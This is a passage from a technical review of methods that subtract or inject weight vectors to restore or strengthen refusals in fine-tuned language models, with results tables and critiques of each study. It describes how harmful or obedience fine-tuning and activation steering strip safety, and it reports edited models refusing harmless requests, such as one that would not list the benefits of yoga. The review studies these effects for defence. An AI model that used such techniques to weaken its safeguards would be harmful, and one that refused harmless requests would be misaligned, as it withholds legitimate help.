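| Fine-tuned with safety examples | 63.3% | 11.0% | 77.4% | 13.0% |

RESTA reduced harmful answers almost to their original level, but it also reduced the new skills almost to theirs. In the worst case, fine-tuning had raised a Qwen-2.5 model's GSM8K score from 54.6% to 77.0%, and RESTA lowered it to 56.3%. Scores on MMLU, the general exam, fell by 1.2 points at most, so the models mainly lost what they had just learned. The safety examples preserved nearly all of the new skill in Llama and slightly improved it in Qwen. They also made Qwen safer than RESTA did, but left Llama somewhat less safe.

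Both teams tested Llama-2-7B-Chat after LoRA training on GSM8K, which allows a direct comparison. In the first experiment, the mathematics score rose from 22.7% to 26.4% and stayed there after subtraction. In Djuhera and colleagues' version, it rose from 22.7% to 27.4% and then fell to 24.9%, losing about half the gain.

The harm vectors may explain some of this difference. Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 94% of the test requests after training on one of the new datasets, and such heavy training may change much more than refusals. The new team also tried keeping only 10% to 50% of the numbers in DARE, instead of 70%, which improved safety but reduced task performance further. Their description of the subtraction is ambiguous. They write that they negate all the harmful LoRA weights, but if they negated both A and B, the two negations would cancel out, as Zhang and colleagues found with GPT-2.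 The drop in harmful answers suggests that they avoided this mistake. They were also promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to get the best out of RESTA.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, studied a harder case, in which the customer's data contains harmful examples. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries and added 1,500 harmful questions and answers to the data. The model gave harmful answers to 59.6% of test questions. RESTA with its default settings lowered this only to 56.4%.

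The team then strengthened the harm vector by training the harmful copy for five passes instead of three, using larger batches, and applying LoRA to more types of weight matrix. The share of harmful answers fell to 0.3% on one task and to 0.1% or less on the other four. But the stronger vector badly hurt performance on three of the five tasks, including detecting AI-written text and translating English into computer commands. Yang and colleagues blame this on the number of weights that RESTA changes.

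They think the default settings failed because the damage was severe. But those settings also did little for models with mild damage. One went from 11.6% harmful answers to 10.0%, and another from 6.6% to 6.7%. The default vector may have been too weak in their setup, which would also explain why strengthening it made such a difference.

Mixing refusals into the customer's data preserved task performance better than the strengthened vector did, but left more harmful answers. The Llama-2 model trained to spot AI-written text, with 1,500 harmful examples in its data, gave harmful answers 56.4% of the time. Adding 1,500 refusals from the same source as the harmful examples cut this to 11.7% without hurting task performance. Refusals from a different source could be much less effective. In one test on a Mistral model, with 500 harmful examples and 500 refusals, they lowered the rate only from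 57.3% to 35.6%.

RESTA can therefore repair a weakened model, but how much of the new skill survives depends heavily on how researchers make the vector. None of these experiments tested jailbreaks, though later studies have tried them on RESTA. Developers still have a strong practical reason to use RESTA because it works on a finished model, whereas they have to add safety examples during fine-tuning. Later methods try to preserve more of the skill by using only part of the vector. *LSSF* (2026), for instance, keeps only its low-rank part.

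### Security vectors

Zhou, Lu and colleagues had earlier used a harmful weight change to prevent fine-tuning from weakening a model's safety (*Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, 2023). Their method adds the change to the model during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. They call the change a security vector, although it is a harm vector in the form of a LoRA file.

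The idea relies on fine-tuning changing the weights very little when the model already gives the example answer a high probability. In the single-score model used earlier to explain gradient ascent, the gradient has size 1 − p for an answer with probability p. If a safe model gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.01, the gradient is 0.99. If adding the security vector raises the probability to 0.95, the gradient falls to 0.05, and the model learns about a twentieth as much from that example. The answers in useful examples still have low probabilities, so the model can learn from them as usual.

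The method has three steps:

1. Freeze the chat model and train a LoRA change, τ, on harmful questions and answers.
2. Fine-tune on the customer's data with τ added to the model, but update only the model's own weights. The combined weights are θ_start + τ + Δ, where Δ is what the model learns.
3. Remove τ, which leaves θ_start + Δ.

The last step subtracts the vector the team added, at λ = 1. Because this removes exactly what was added, it cannot remove too much. In RESTA, the customised model has already learned the harmful behaviour, and subtraction has to counteract it with a vector that may not match it. The method described here depends on keeping harmful behaviour out of Δ.

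The security vector might stop working as the model's own weights change during fine-tuning. To prepare for this, the team also updated those weights on the harmful data while training the vector, with several updates to the vector for each update to the model.

The test used Llama-2-7B-Chat and a security vector made from 100 harmful examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of answers that got the worst score, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. The new task was to memorise details about 100 invented people and repeat those details in a fixed format.

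| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the security vector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 23% | 0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 47% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 55% | 0% |
| 10 examples of total obedience | 60% | 0% |
| New task only | 4% | 0% |
| New task and 1,000 harmful examples | 54% | 0% |

The security vector worked against ten times as many harmful examples as were used to make it, all of them new. Models trained with it learned the new task perfectly, and their MMLU scores hardly changed. The examples of total obedience taught the model to call itself an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and contained no harmful requests. After training on them with the security vector, the model still used this name but refused to explain how to shoplift.

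School mathematics was an exception. After training on 1,000 harmful examples, the GSM8K score fell from 22.2% to 19.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 20.5% with the security vector. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned something else from the harmful data that weakened its reasoning, or may have trained for too long.

Counting only the worst score could hide milder harm, but it probably hid little, because the average scores were also close to the minimum of 1. The new task is a bigger limitation, because memorising invented biographies has little in common with following instructions. Alpaca would have been a more demanding test. The harmful training examples and one of the three test sets also came from the same collection as the security vector's data.

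The method is sensitive to the learning rate. When the team fine-tuned at five times the rate they had used to make the security vector, harmful answers increased but stayed well below the level after ordinary fine-tuning. A new vector made at the higher rate solved the problem. The team used only 20 harmful requests for this check.

Security vectors suit a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, because the company runs the training and can add and remove the vector. They can't repair a model that has already lost its safety. A company that publishes a model's weights also can't make other people use security vectors.

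## Choosing which weights to change

Subtracting a harm vector also changes weights that the model needs for other tasks, and adjusting λ cannot separate this side effect from the removal of harmful behaviour. Several methods therefore subtract only part of the vector or edit only part of the model. They choose that part by the size of each weight's change, by directions within each weight matrix, or by layer.

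### Safety Arithmetic

Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, select by size. They assume that the weights harmful fine-tuning changed most are the ones that matter most for harmful behaviour. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful questions and answers, and compute the harm vector τ as usual.
2. Trim the vector by keeping the 10% of its numbers that are furthest from zero and setting the rest to zero.
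3. Subtract the trimmed vector from the model.
4. While the edited model runs, shift its activations towards those of safe answers.

For the i-th weight, the second and third steps are

τ_trim,i = τ_i if |τ_i| is among the largest 10%, and 0 otherwise

θ_new = θ − λτ_trim

If harmful fine-tuning changed ten weights by 0.30, −0.12, 0.08 and seven smaller amounts, trimming keeps only the 0.30. Subtracting this change at λ = 2 lowers that weight by 0.60 and leaves the other nine unchanged. TIES, a method for merging several models into one, begins with the same kind of trimming.

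The fourth step changes no weights. Activations are the numbers that a model computes in each layer while it processes text. The team gives the model harmful questions with safe answers and with unsafe ones, and finds the main direction v in which the two sets of activations differ. During use, they add this direction to each layer's activations h, with a strength a:

h_new = h + av

The result therefore combines two different methods, but Hazra and colleagues also tested subtraction without the shift and compared the trimmed vector with the whole one.

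They tested two aligned chat models, Llama-2 and Mistral, on five sets of harmful requests. On AdvBench, a set of 520 requests, the original Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 19.81%. Subtracting the trimmed vector lowered this to 12.88%, but subtracting the whole vector raised it to 21.73%. Across both models and all five sets, subtracting the whole vector made the model less safe in nine of ten comparisons. On models already weakened by fine-tuning, subtracting either vector reduced harmful answers.

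Hazra and colleagues also report that the complete method reduces over-refusal, measured on XSTest, and maintains the models' general abilities. It is unusual to reduce both over-refusal and harmful answers, since training on refusals tends to increase over-refusal. But the complete method includes the activation shift, so these improvements may not be due to subtraction alone.

The team trained the harm vector on NicheHazardQA, which is also one of the five test sets, so the results on that set probably overstate how well the method generalises. The tests were also limited to models with no more than seven billion weights.

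### Why the whole vector may have backfired

On AdvBench, the whole vector raised the number of successful requests from 103 to 113. By the formula used earlier for the GPT-2 results, this difference of 1.9 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it could easily be chance. The drop to 67 with the trimmed vector is about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. So are nine rises in ten comparisons, because a fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten throws only about once in 93 attempts. However, the ten comparisons come from only two edited models, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent experiments.

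The subtraction may have been too strong. The paper's appendix says that λ varied between 2 and 3, without giving separate values for the trimmed and whole vectors, and the team did not search for the best settings. RESTA, the repair method described in the previous section, used 0.5. At λ = 2 or 3, the straight-line approximation may no longer hold. In the earlier example of curvature, subtraction changes the output by

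−0.5λ + 0.2λ²

This is zero at λ = 2.5 and +0.3 at λ = 3. A large enough subtraction can therefore increase the output it was meant to reduce. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that combining task vectors can produce behaviour that simple linear models do not predict.

These values of λ may be too high for other models. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used Safety Arithmetic as a baseline on versions of Llama-3 and set λ between 0.3 and 0.5 to preserve the models' ability to generate text.

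Trimming also shortens the vector. If the changes followed a normal distribution, the largest 10% would account for about 44% of the vector's squared length, so the trimmed vector would be about 66% as long as the whole one. Subtracting it at λ = 3 would then move the model about as far as subtracting the whole vector at λ = 2. Some of trimming's apparent benefit may therefore come from making a smaller edit. To separate this effect from that of the choice of weights, one could subtract the whole vector at several lower values of λ, and subtract a random 10% of its entries, scaled to the same length as the trimmed vector.

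Another possibility is that reversing the smaller changes does cause harm. Many of them may relate more to the format of the training answers or to following instructions than to harmful content. Reversing all of them two or three times over could disturb the model's refusals along with its other behaviour. An aligned model has more refusals to lose, while a weakened one gives more harmful answers to begin with, so even a crude edit could improve it. This would explain why subtracting the whole vector helped only the weakened models.

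Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true. The experiment is good evidence that the whole vector can make an aligned model less safe at a high λ. It is much weaker evidence that harmful behaviour is located in the largest 10% of the changes.

### Ethos

A large change to a single weight may mean little by itself, because weights work together. Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Ethos*, therefore look for large changes along the main directions of each weight matrix. To find them, they use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

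W = Σ s_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each part responds to one input direction, v_k, and writes its result along one output direction, u_k, with strength s_k. If U contains all the output directions and V all the input directions, the harm vector for that matrix can be expressed in the same terms:

S = Uᵀ τ V

Each entry of S gives the size of the harmful change for one pair of input and output directions. Ethos keeps an entry only if its absolute value is at least 3% of the largest one. If the largest is 10, it keeps an entry of 0.5 and drops one of 0.2. It then rebuilds the vector from the remaining entries:

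τ_filtered = U S_filtered Vᵀ

The filter is based on the idea that a pre-trained model already has plenty of general knowledge, so training it on more of the same should change the model only slightly. Large entries should then reflect something new, such as toxicity.

Ethos also uses a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on harmless text of the same kind. With τ_harmless for that copy's task vector, the edited model is

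θ_new = θ_start + τ_harmless − λτ_filtered

U and V come from the matrices of this harmless copy.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on OPT-1.3B, using *Civil Comments* for both the toxic and the harmless text. All the edited models in the table use λ = 0.6.

| Version | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.5% | 12.5 |
| Plain subtraction | 1.0% | 16.6 |
| Filter, no harmless vector | 1.5% | 16.6 |
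| Harmless vector, no filter | 1.0% | 12.7 |
| Ethos | 0.0% | 12.6 |

Ethos nearly eliminated the damage from plain subtraction, but its filter contributed little. Adding the harmless vector without any filter lowered perplexity from 16.6 to 12.7. Adding the filter as well lowered it only to 12.6, and the filter did not help at all without the harmless vector. These results suggest that the harmless vector directly accounts for most of the improvement, which is a simpler explanation than Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the harmless data is needed to align the directions before filtering.

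Suppose that τ = c + h, where c is what the model learns from any online comments and h is what it learns only from toxic ones. If the harmless copy learns just c, the total change without the filter is

c − λ(c + h) = (1 − λ)c − λh

At λ = 0.6 this is 0.4c − 0.6h, so Ethos partly trains the model on harmless text as well as subtracting. Plain subtraction would give −0.6c − 0.6h, pushing the model away from ordinary comments as strongly as from toxic ones. The original GPT-2 experiment could not rule out this side effect, and these results suggest that it can cause substantial damage.

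Filtering also made little difference in other tests. The team compared the filtered and unfiltered versions on Alpaca-7B using 200 instructions, with the harmless vector in both. At λ = 0.5, toxic answers fell from 10.5% to 6.0% without the filter and 5.0% with it, a difference of two answers. Scores on five tests of general ability changed little in either case. The team also tried to make GPT-Neo forget memorised passages, with no harmless vector to add. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, plain subtraction at λ = 0.5 cut the share of passages it could reproduce exactly from 44.7% to 19.8%, and the filtered version cut it to 20.8%.

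Damirchi and colleagues instead compare a toxic vector with vectors for other tasks and subtract only the components it doesn't share with them. The model's other abilities declined more slowly as λ increased when they used more vectors for comparison, and the decline was worst with only two. This fits the explanation for Ethos, because both methods avoid subtracting what toxic training has in common with other training.

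### Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic

Chen and colleagues select whole layers. They aim to leave out the part of the vector that strengthens instruction-following. To find it, they also use the base model, meaning the version before instruction training. This gives a second vector, which they call the instruction vector:

u = θ_start − θ_base

The total change from the base model to the harmful copy is then u + τ. For each layer i, the method computes the cosine similarity

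cos(u_i + τ_i, u_i)

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The rule for subtraction is

τ_selected,i = τ_i if the similarity is below 0.95, and 0 otherwise

θ_new = θ − λτ_selected

This left only about 10% of the layer vectors. For experiments that add task vectors, Chen and colleagues instead give every layer a weight based on its rank, and the least similar layer gets the most weight. In a 32-layer model, the layer at rank 16 gets a weight of 0.5 under their linear rule and 0.8 under their logarithmic rule.

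Researchers made a harm vector from an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B, trained to refuse less often, and subtracted it from five versions of Llama-3 adapted to Chinese, German, Japanese, Russian and Thai. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to 330 translated requests from 1 to 5. The German model's average fell from 3.60 to 2.57, and performance in each language stayed about the same. A harm vector made mostly from English data can therefore work on models adapted to other languages.

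The paper also says the scores fell below 2 in all five languages, which contradicts the German figure. The comparison with plain subtraction is not quite fair, because the layer-aware version used λ = 1.0 and the plain version used λ = 0.8.

The selection rule measures something slightly different from what the explanation suggests. The harm vector τ is usually small compared with the instruction vector u, and in that case u + τ points almost the same way as u whatever the direction of τ. Suppose that τ_i is perpendicular to u_i and q times as long. The similarity is then

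1/√(1 + q²)

This falls below 0.95 only when q exceeds about 0.33. In such a case, the rule keeps a layer if harmful fine-tuning changed it at least a third as much as instruction training did. The rule is therefore partly another way of selecting the largest changes, one layer at a time.

The method could also miss layers where harmful fine-tuning has partly reversed safety training, which is an obvious way to make a model harmful. The difference between a chat model and its base model includes the effects of both safety training and instruction-following training. If harmful fine-tuning reversed half of that difference in some layer, then τ_i = −0.5u_i and u_i + τ_i = 0.5u_i. The similarity would be exactly 1, so the method would leave the layer unchanged.

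Adding vectors provides another test, because if part of the harm vector contains the harmful behaviour, adding that part should make a model harmful. When Chen and colleagues added a harm vector and a mathematics vector to Gemma-2-9B, both at λ = 1, the model's average harmfulness score was 3.98 with plain addition and 2.29 with layer weights. The lower score is not surprising, because the linear weights average about half and so weaken the vector.

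With the harm vector at λ = 1.5 and the mathematics vector at 0.5, the layer-weighted version scored 3.89 and the plain version 3.71. Perplexity was 10.3 with layer weighting and 11.5 without it. Layer weighting seems to prevent some of the damage to the model, but the size of the benefit is hard to judge from only a few values of λ.

In Gemma, the layers where harmful fine-tuning least resembled instruction training mostly came after layer 20, especially between layers 26 and 30. The paper's explanation is that early layers process the request and later ones produce the answer. However, the pattern was similar for mathematics and coding, so fine-tuning may have distinctive effects in these layers whether or not the data is harmful.

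### SafeMERGE

Djuhera and colleagues proposed SafeMERGE as an alternative to RESTA. It takes a model fine-tuned for some task and blends parts of it with a copy of the original model that has had extra safety training, rather than subtracting a harm vector. Both models are fine-tuned with LoRA, so each matrix has a task change, Δ_task, and a safety change, Δ_safe.

To decide which matrices to blend, the method first computes the difference between the chat model and its base model, V = W_chat − W_base. It uses V to build

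C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. Multiplying a change by C emphasises the output directions in which alignment training altered the matrix most. The score is the cosine similarity between the task change and the emphasised version:

ρ = cos(Δ_task, CΔ_task)

A low score means that the task change has little in common with those directions. If ρ is below a threshold, usually around 0.7, the matrix gets a weighted average:

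Δ_new = wΔ_task + (1 − w)Δ_safe

SafeMERGE worked best with blending weights around w = 0.7 or 0.8, which kept most of the task change in the blended matrices. Matrices that scored above the threshold kept all of it. In Llama-2, SafeMERGE blended 28 of the 64 matrices trained with LoRA.

SafeLoRA, an earlier method by Hsu and colleagues, uses the same score but does not use a safety-trained copy. It projects the selected task changes onto the alignment directions. The table compares the two methods' results, averaged over mathematics and medical questions for two models in each family.

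| Version | Llama, task accuracy | Llama, harmful answers | Qwen, task accuracy | Qwen, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 64.3% | 23.0% | 76.4% | 23.4% |
| Fine-tuned, then SafeLoRA | 63.4% | 13.2% | 78.6% | 19.6% |
| SafeMERGE | 64.2% | 8.4% | 77.8% | 9.5% |

SafeMERGE kept nearly all of the new skill and reduced harmful answers to about their original level in Llama and well below it in Qwen. RESTA reached similar safety in Llama only by losing most of the gain in accuracy. A second judge model gave similar results. SafeLoRA used the same kind of selection but was clearly less safe, so the safety-trained copy probably accounts for much of SafeMERGE's advantage. That copy learned from up to 2,500 safety examples, so SafeMERGE is a way of adding safety fine-tuning after a model has learned the new skill.

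The score can't show whether a task change strengthens the alignment training or undoes it, because reversing the sign of Δ_task also reverses the sign of CΔ_task and leaves ρ the same. The paper says that the method merges layers whose changes are perpendicular or opposed to the safety direction, but ρ is never negative, so it can't detect opposition. If fine-tuning reversed alignment training along its main directions, the score could be high and SafeMERGE would leave the matrix unchanged. Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic has a similar limitation.

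Djuhera and colleagues tested whether the direction of the change was a better guide than its size. In Llama-3.1 fine-tuned on mathematics, selecting by cosine similarity gave 8.8% harmful answers and 78.5% accuracy. Selecting by Euclidean distance, which also depends on size, gave 17.4% harmful answers and 42.1% accuracy. That accuracy is far below both the original model's 73.8% and the fine-tuned model's 78.2%. Blending in a modest share of the safety change seems unlikely to cause such a drop, so something else may have gone wrong in that baseline. A fairer control would blend the same number of randomly chosen matrices. The team found that blending only eight matrices already reduced harmful answers substantially, which suggests that the exact choice may not matter much.

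The same study casts some doubt on trimming. When the team replaced the weighted average with TIES, which trims small changes and settles conflicts of sign, the results were good for Llama-2 on mathematics. In the other seven tests, the models lost most or all of their new skill, and in six of those tests they gave more harmful answers than with the weighted average. For example, switching to TIES lowered Qwen-2.5's accuracy on mathematics from 78.4% to 56.7% and raised its rate of harmful answers from 10.1% to 15.5%. These results show that small changes can matter. They do not directly conflict with the results for Safety Arithmetic, because TIES here combined a useful change with a safe one, whereas Safety Arithmetic trims a harmful change before subtracting it.

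### Where harmful behaviour is stored

These methods make incompatible assumptions about where a model stores harmful behaviour.

| Method | What it selects | Where harmful behaviour should be |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Arithmetic | The 10% of weights that changed most | In separate weights anywhere in the model |
| Ethos | Large changes between a matrix's main directions | In patterns spread across many weights |
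| Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic | Layers where the change stands out from instruction training | In a few layers, mostly later ones |
| SafeMERGE | Matrices whose task change misses the main alignment directions | In matrices that drifted away from alignment training |

All of them reduced harmful or toxic answers, but this does not show that all the assumptions are correct. A harmful answer depends on many parts of a model working together, so changing any of several parts could prevent it.

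The first three methods rely, at least in part, on large weight changes being the harmful ones. This seems reasonable when harmfulness is the main thing in the training data that is new to the model, but less so when the data also has an unfamiliar format, subject or style, because learning those can require large changes too. Toxic comments have a distinctive style as well as toxic content, and the Ethos filter had little effect on them.

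SafeMERGE depends more on direction, but the evidence from Ponkshe and colleagues, discussed earlier, gives reason to doubt that the main directions of alignment training are specific to safety.

Ethos and the work of Damirchi and colleagues suggest comparing the harm vector with vectors from harmless training, which is more promising than selecting weights by size. For a chat model, one could fine-tune a second copy on harmless requests with equally obliging answers in the same format, then remove what the two vectors share from the harm vector before subtracting it. This should protect the model's ability to follow instructions better than trimming does, because it uses evidence about which changes are specific to harm.

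## What the subtraction does to refusals

Subtracting a harm vector would not teach a model to refuse, even if the vector contained only harmful behaviour. The subtraction makes harmful answers less likely, and what replaces them depends on the other replies the model tends to give. Suppose an edit cuts the probability of a harmful answer by nine-tenths, and the other replies share the freed probability in proportion to how likely they already were. The table compares the results for a base model, which has had no safety training, and an aligned one.

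| Reply to a harmful request | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 60% → 6% | 20% → 2% |
| Bland or off-topic reply | 38% → 89% | 10% → 12% |
| Refusal | 2% → 5% | 70% → 86% |

After subtraction, the base model is much less harmful but still almost never refuses, whereas the aligned model gives refusals it had already learned. In practice, edits also change the other replies and can garble them. *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) prints two replies from a model after unlearning, neither of them a refusal. Asked about killing people, the model produced a row of # signs. Asked how to steal money, it replied that it was unsure but thought this was illegal. By contrast, pruning in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* sometimes produced models that refused almost every request involving harmful content, including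 requests only to detect or explain the harm.

### How judges score each reply

A judge that sorts answers only into safe and unsafe gives the same score to a refusal, a change of subject and gibberish. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) therefore scores refusal and safety separately, using a search for stock phrases to detect refusals and a separate model to judge safety. The judge in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has separate labels for gibberish and for replies that avoid harm without refusing. The table shows how each kind of judge should score five replies to a harmful request.

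| Reply | Safe/unsafe judge | Refusal detector | Judge with more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | Unsafe | No refusal | Harmful |
| Clear refusal | Safe | Refusal | Safe and coherent |
| Bland remark | Safe | No refusal | Non-refusal |
| Change of subject | Safe | No refusal | Non-refusal |
| Gibberish | Safe | No refusal | Gibberish |

Using only one of these measures can badly mislead. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, pushed the activations of a Llama model towards those of a compliant character. Refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, while 42% of the answers got past the model's refusals and another 56% were incoherent or otherwise broken. A standard score for harmful answers reached only 7%, which on its own would suggest a fairly safe model.

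A harmless reply can also be better than a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to give whatever safe help they can, and the paper's helpfulness scale puts a flat refusal at the lowest level. Developers who do want refusals still have to measure how often the model refuses.

### C-ΔΘ

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, edit a model's refusals directly. Their method looks for the parts of the network that carry refusal and confines the weight change to them:

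1. Pair harmful requests with harmless ones of similar form. One pair asks for three words for plotting a heist and three adjectives that describe a day.
2. Score the parts of the network by how strongly they affect whether a reply begins as a refusal. The parts are columns of the matrix that ends each layer's feed-forward block, the half of the layer that processes each token separately.
3. Keep the 15% to 20% of columns with the highest scores. These form the circuit, which holds less than 5% of the model's weights.
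4. Train two copies of the model on the harmful requests, changing only the circuit. One copy learns to open with a refusal, such as "I must politely decline", and the other with agreement, such as "Sure! Allow me to".
5. Subtract the agreeing copy from the refusing one, and add the difference to the original model.

The scores in step 2 depend on a measure of how close the model is to refusing:

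J = KL(p_refuse ‖ p) − KL(p_comply ‖ p)

Here p is the model's set of probabilities for the first token of its reply, p_refuse and p_comply are typical sets for refusals and compliant replies, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The method moves the model's internal activity in small steps from its values for the harmless request to those for the harmful one, and averages the gradient of J along the way. A column scores highly if its activity changes a lot and J is sensitive to that change. Kasliwal and colleagues mistakenly describe a high J as a sign of refusal, but this does not matter because they use only the absolute size of each score.

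The edit in step 5 is

θ_new = θ_start + λ(θ_refuse − θ_comply)

This method adds the task vector from a copy of the model trained to refuse and subtracts the one from a copy trained to comply, both scaled by λ. Anything the two copies learn in common, such as the style of the requests, cancels out. Preference vectors, covered in the next section, rely on a similar contrast. The complying copy learns only how to begin an answer, so subtracting its vector should make the model less willing to help without removing any harmful knowledge.

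The baseline takes the same kind of difference, but its LoRA training can change every layer. The team chose the baseline's λ so that it would refuse about as many harmful requests as the circuit edit. The table shows averages over six Llama and Gemma models.

| Type of request | Harmful refused: original | Whole network | Circuit | Harmless refused: whole network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
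| Crime | 35.2% | 83.2% | 83.5% | 17.6% | 3.7% |
| Hate | 56.8% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| Health | 12.0% | 58.0% | 49.4% | 18.5% | 5.7% |
| Legal | 3.3% | 35.7% | 33.1% | 8.9% | 5.3% |
| Sexual | 8.7% | 58.0% | 62.9% | 13.7% | 4.5% |

Before editing, the models refused about 1% of harmless requests. The gap between the two edits was largest for Llama-3.2-3B on crime, where both edited versions refused about 80% of harmful requests, but the whole-network version also refused 37.4% of harmless ones, compared with 1.8% for the circuit version. Across the 30 combinations of model and subject, refusals of harmless requests exceeded 10% in 16 with the whole-network edit and in one with the circuit edit. The team tested ability in two models and found little loss, except that Llama-3.2-3B lost 6 points on MMLU after the crime edit.

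A revised version of the paper gives reason to doubt that the benefit comes from selecting the circuit. It tests the whole-network edit on Gemma-3-4B at several values of λ, the edit's strength, and refusals of harmless requests depend heavily on that value. With the health edit, they rose from 4.2% at λ = 1 to 40.2% at λ = 1.5. For the whole-network edit at λ = 1, the difference between the harmful and harmless refusal rates averaged 62 points over the five subjects, compared with 63 for the circuit edit and 61 for an edit to the same kind of matrix without selecting columns. So in this model, choosing λ well worked about as well as finding the circuit.

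The team also tried editing the lowest-scoring columns. In Gemma-3-4B, this produced more refusals of health requests than the circuit edit did (82.8% compared with 47.2%), but it also raised refusals of harmless requests to 36.4%. In Llama-3.2-3B, editing the low-scoring columns mostly had less effect. Refusals can therefore come from outside the circuit, although the circuit may help to keep them selective. A narrow edit also does not always do less damage to a model's abilities. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) reports that when researchers added refusals to Gemma-2-9B by changing its activations, a broad change reduced the model's abilities less than boosting a few selected features did.

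A bigger problem is that refusing some of the requests labelled "harmful" makes no one safer. One of the health examples asks for three words on feeling unwell, and one of the legal examples asks for three terms defining a court verdict. The harmless test set consists of general instructions, so a model that refused everything about health or law could get a perfect score. The experiment shows that the edit can make a model refuse chosen subjects, but not that the model can tell a dangerous question from an innocent one on the same subject.

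### Rank-one safety injection

*Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) introduces rank-one safety injection (ROSI), which strengthens refusals without making a harmful copy or fine-tuning. ROSI uses the finding in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. Adding that direction to the activations can also make a model refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

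To find the direction, the team runs the model on 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions, averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is s. The edit then changes every matrix W that writes to the activations passed from layer to layer:

W_new = W + λ s w̄ᵀ

where w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input a, the new output is

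W_new a = Wa + λ(w̄ · a)s

The number w̄ · a is the average of the entries in Wa. If Wa is (3, 1, −1), the average is 1, and at λ = 0.1 the edit adds 0.1s. Nothing in the formula makes this addition larger for harmful requests or guarantees that it points towards refusal, so any selectivity must come from the rest of the model. A small addition is probably enough to make the model refuse a request that already looks harmful, while most other requests stay well short of being refused.

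Abu Shairah and colleagues tested nine aligned models on the harmful questions in CATQA and on 512 instructions from Alpaca. These are six of the results:

| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.8% → 99.6% | 99.6% → 98.6% |
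| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 99.8% → 100% | 98.8% → 99.8% |

After the subtraction, the models left only slightly more harmless requests unanswered, except for the two smallest models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the unanswered share rose from 1.4% to 8.6%. These requests were ordinary Alpaca instructions, which are an easy test because few of them sound dangerous. The "harm refusal" measure counts evasive replies as refusals, because its judge, Llama Guard 3, labels answers only as safe or unsafe. Widespread gibberish is unlikely to explain the gains in harm refusal, since MMLU scores changed by at most 0.6 points.

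ROSI amplifies refusals that a model can already produce. Developers had deliberately trained some of the models not to refuse, so the team had to give these models written instructions to reject harmful requests while it measured s. In one Qwen-based model, the edit raised safe answers from 50.0% to 86.0% with these instructions but lowered them to 33.6% without them. ROSI also did little to repair damage from ordinary fine-tuning. After Llama-2-7B-Chat had trained on Dolly, the edit raised its safe answers only from 82.7% to 85.5%, recovering about a sixth of the loss. RESTA recovered about two-thirds of the loss in LoRA versions of the same model, although with different training data and a different judge.

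### When refusal displaces recognition

Recognising harm and refusing are partly separate inside a model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in one multilingual model, the activation direction that marks a request as harmful was nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanies a refusal (cosine similarity of at most 0.10 in any layer). An edit could therefore strengthen refusal while weakening the model's recognition of harm.

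Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested whether a merged model could keep two separately learned skills. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model from Google, to grade medical requests for harm on a four-level scale, and another to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the copies in equal proportions using four methods. One of these, SLERP, averages the weights along an arc instead of a straight line.

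| Model | Correct harm grade | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 7.1% |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 26.2% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 19.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 19.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 25.7% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 27.1% |

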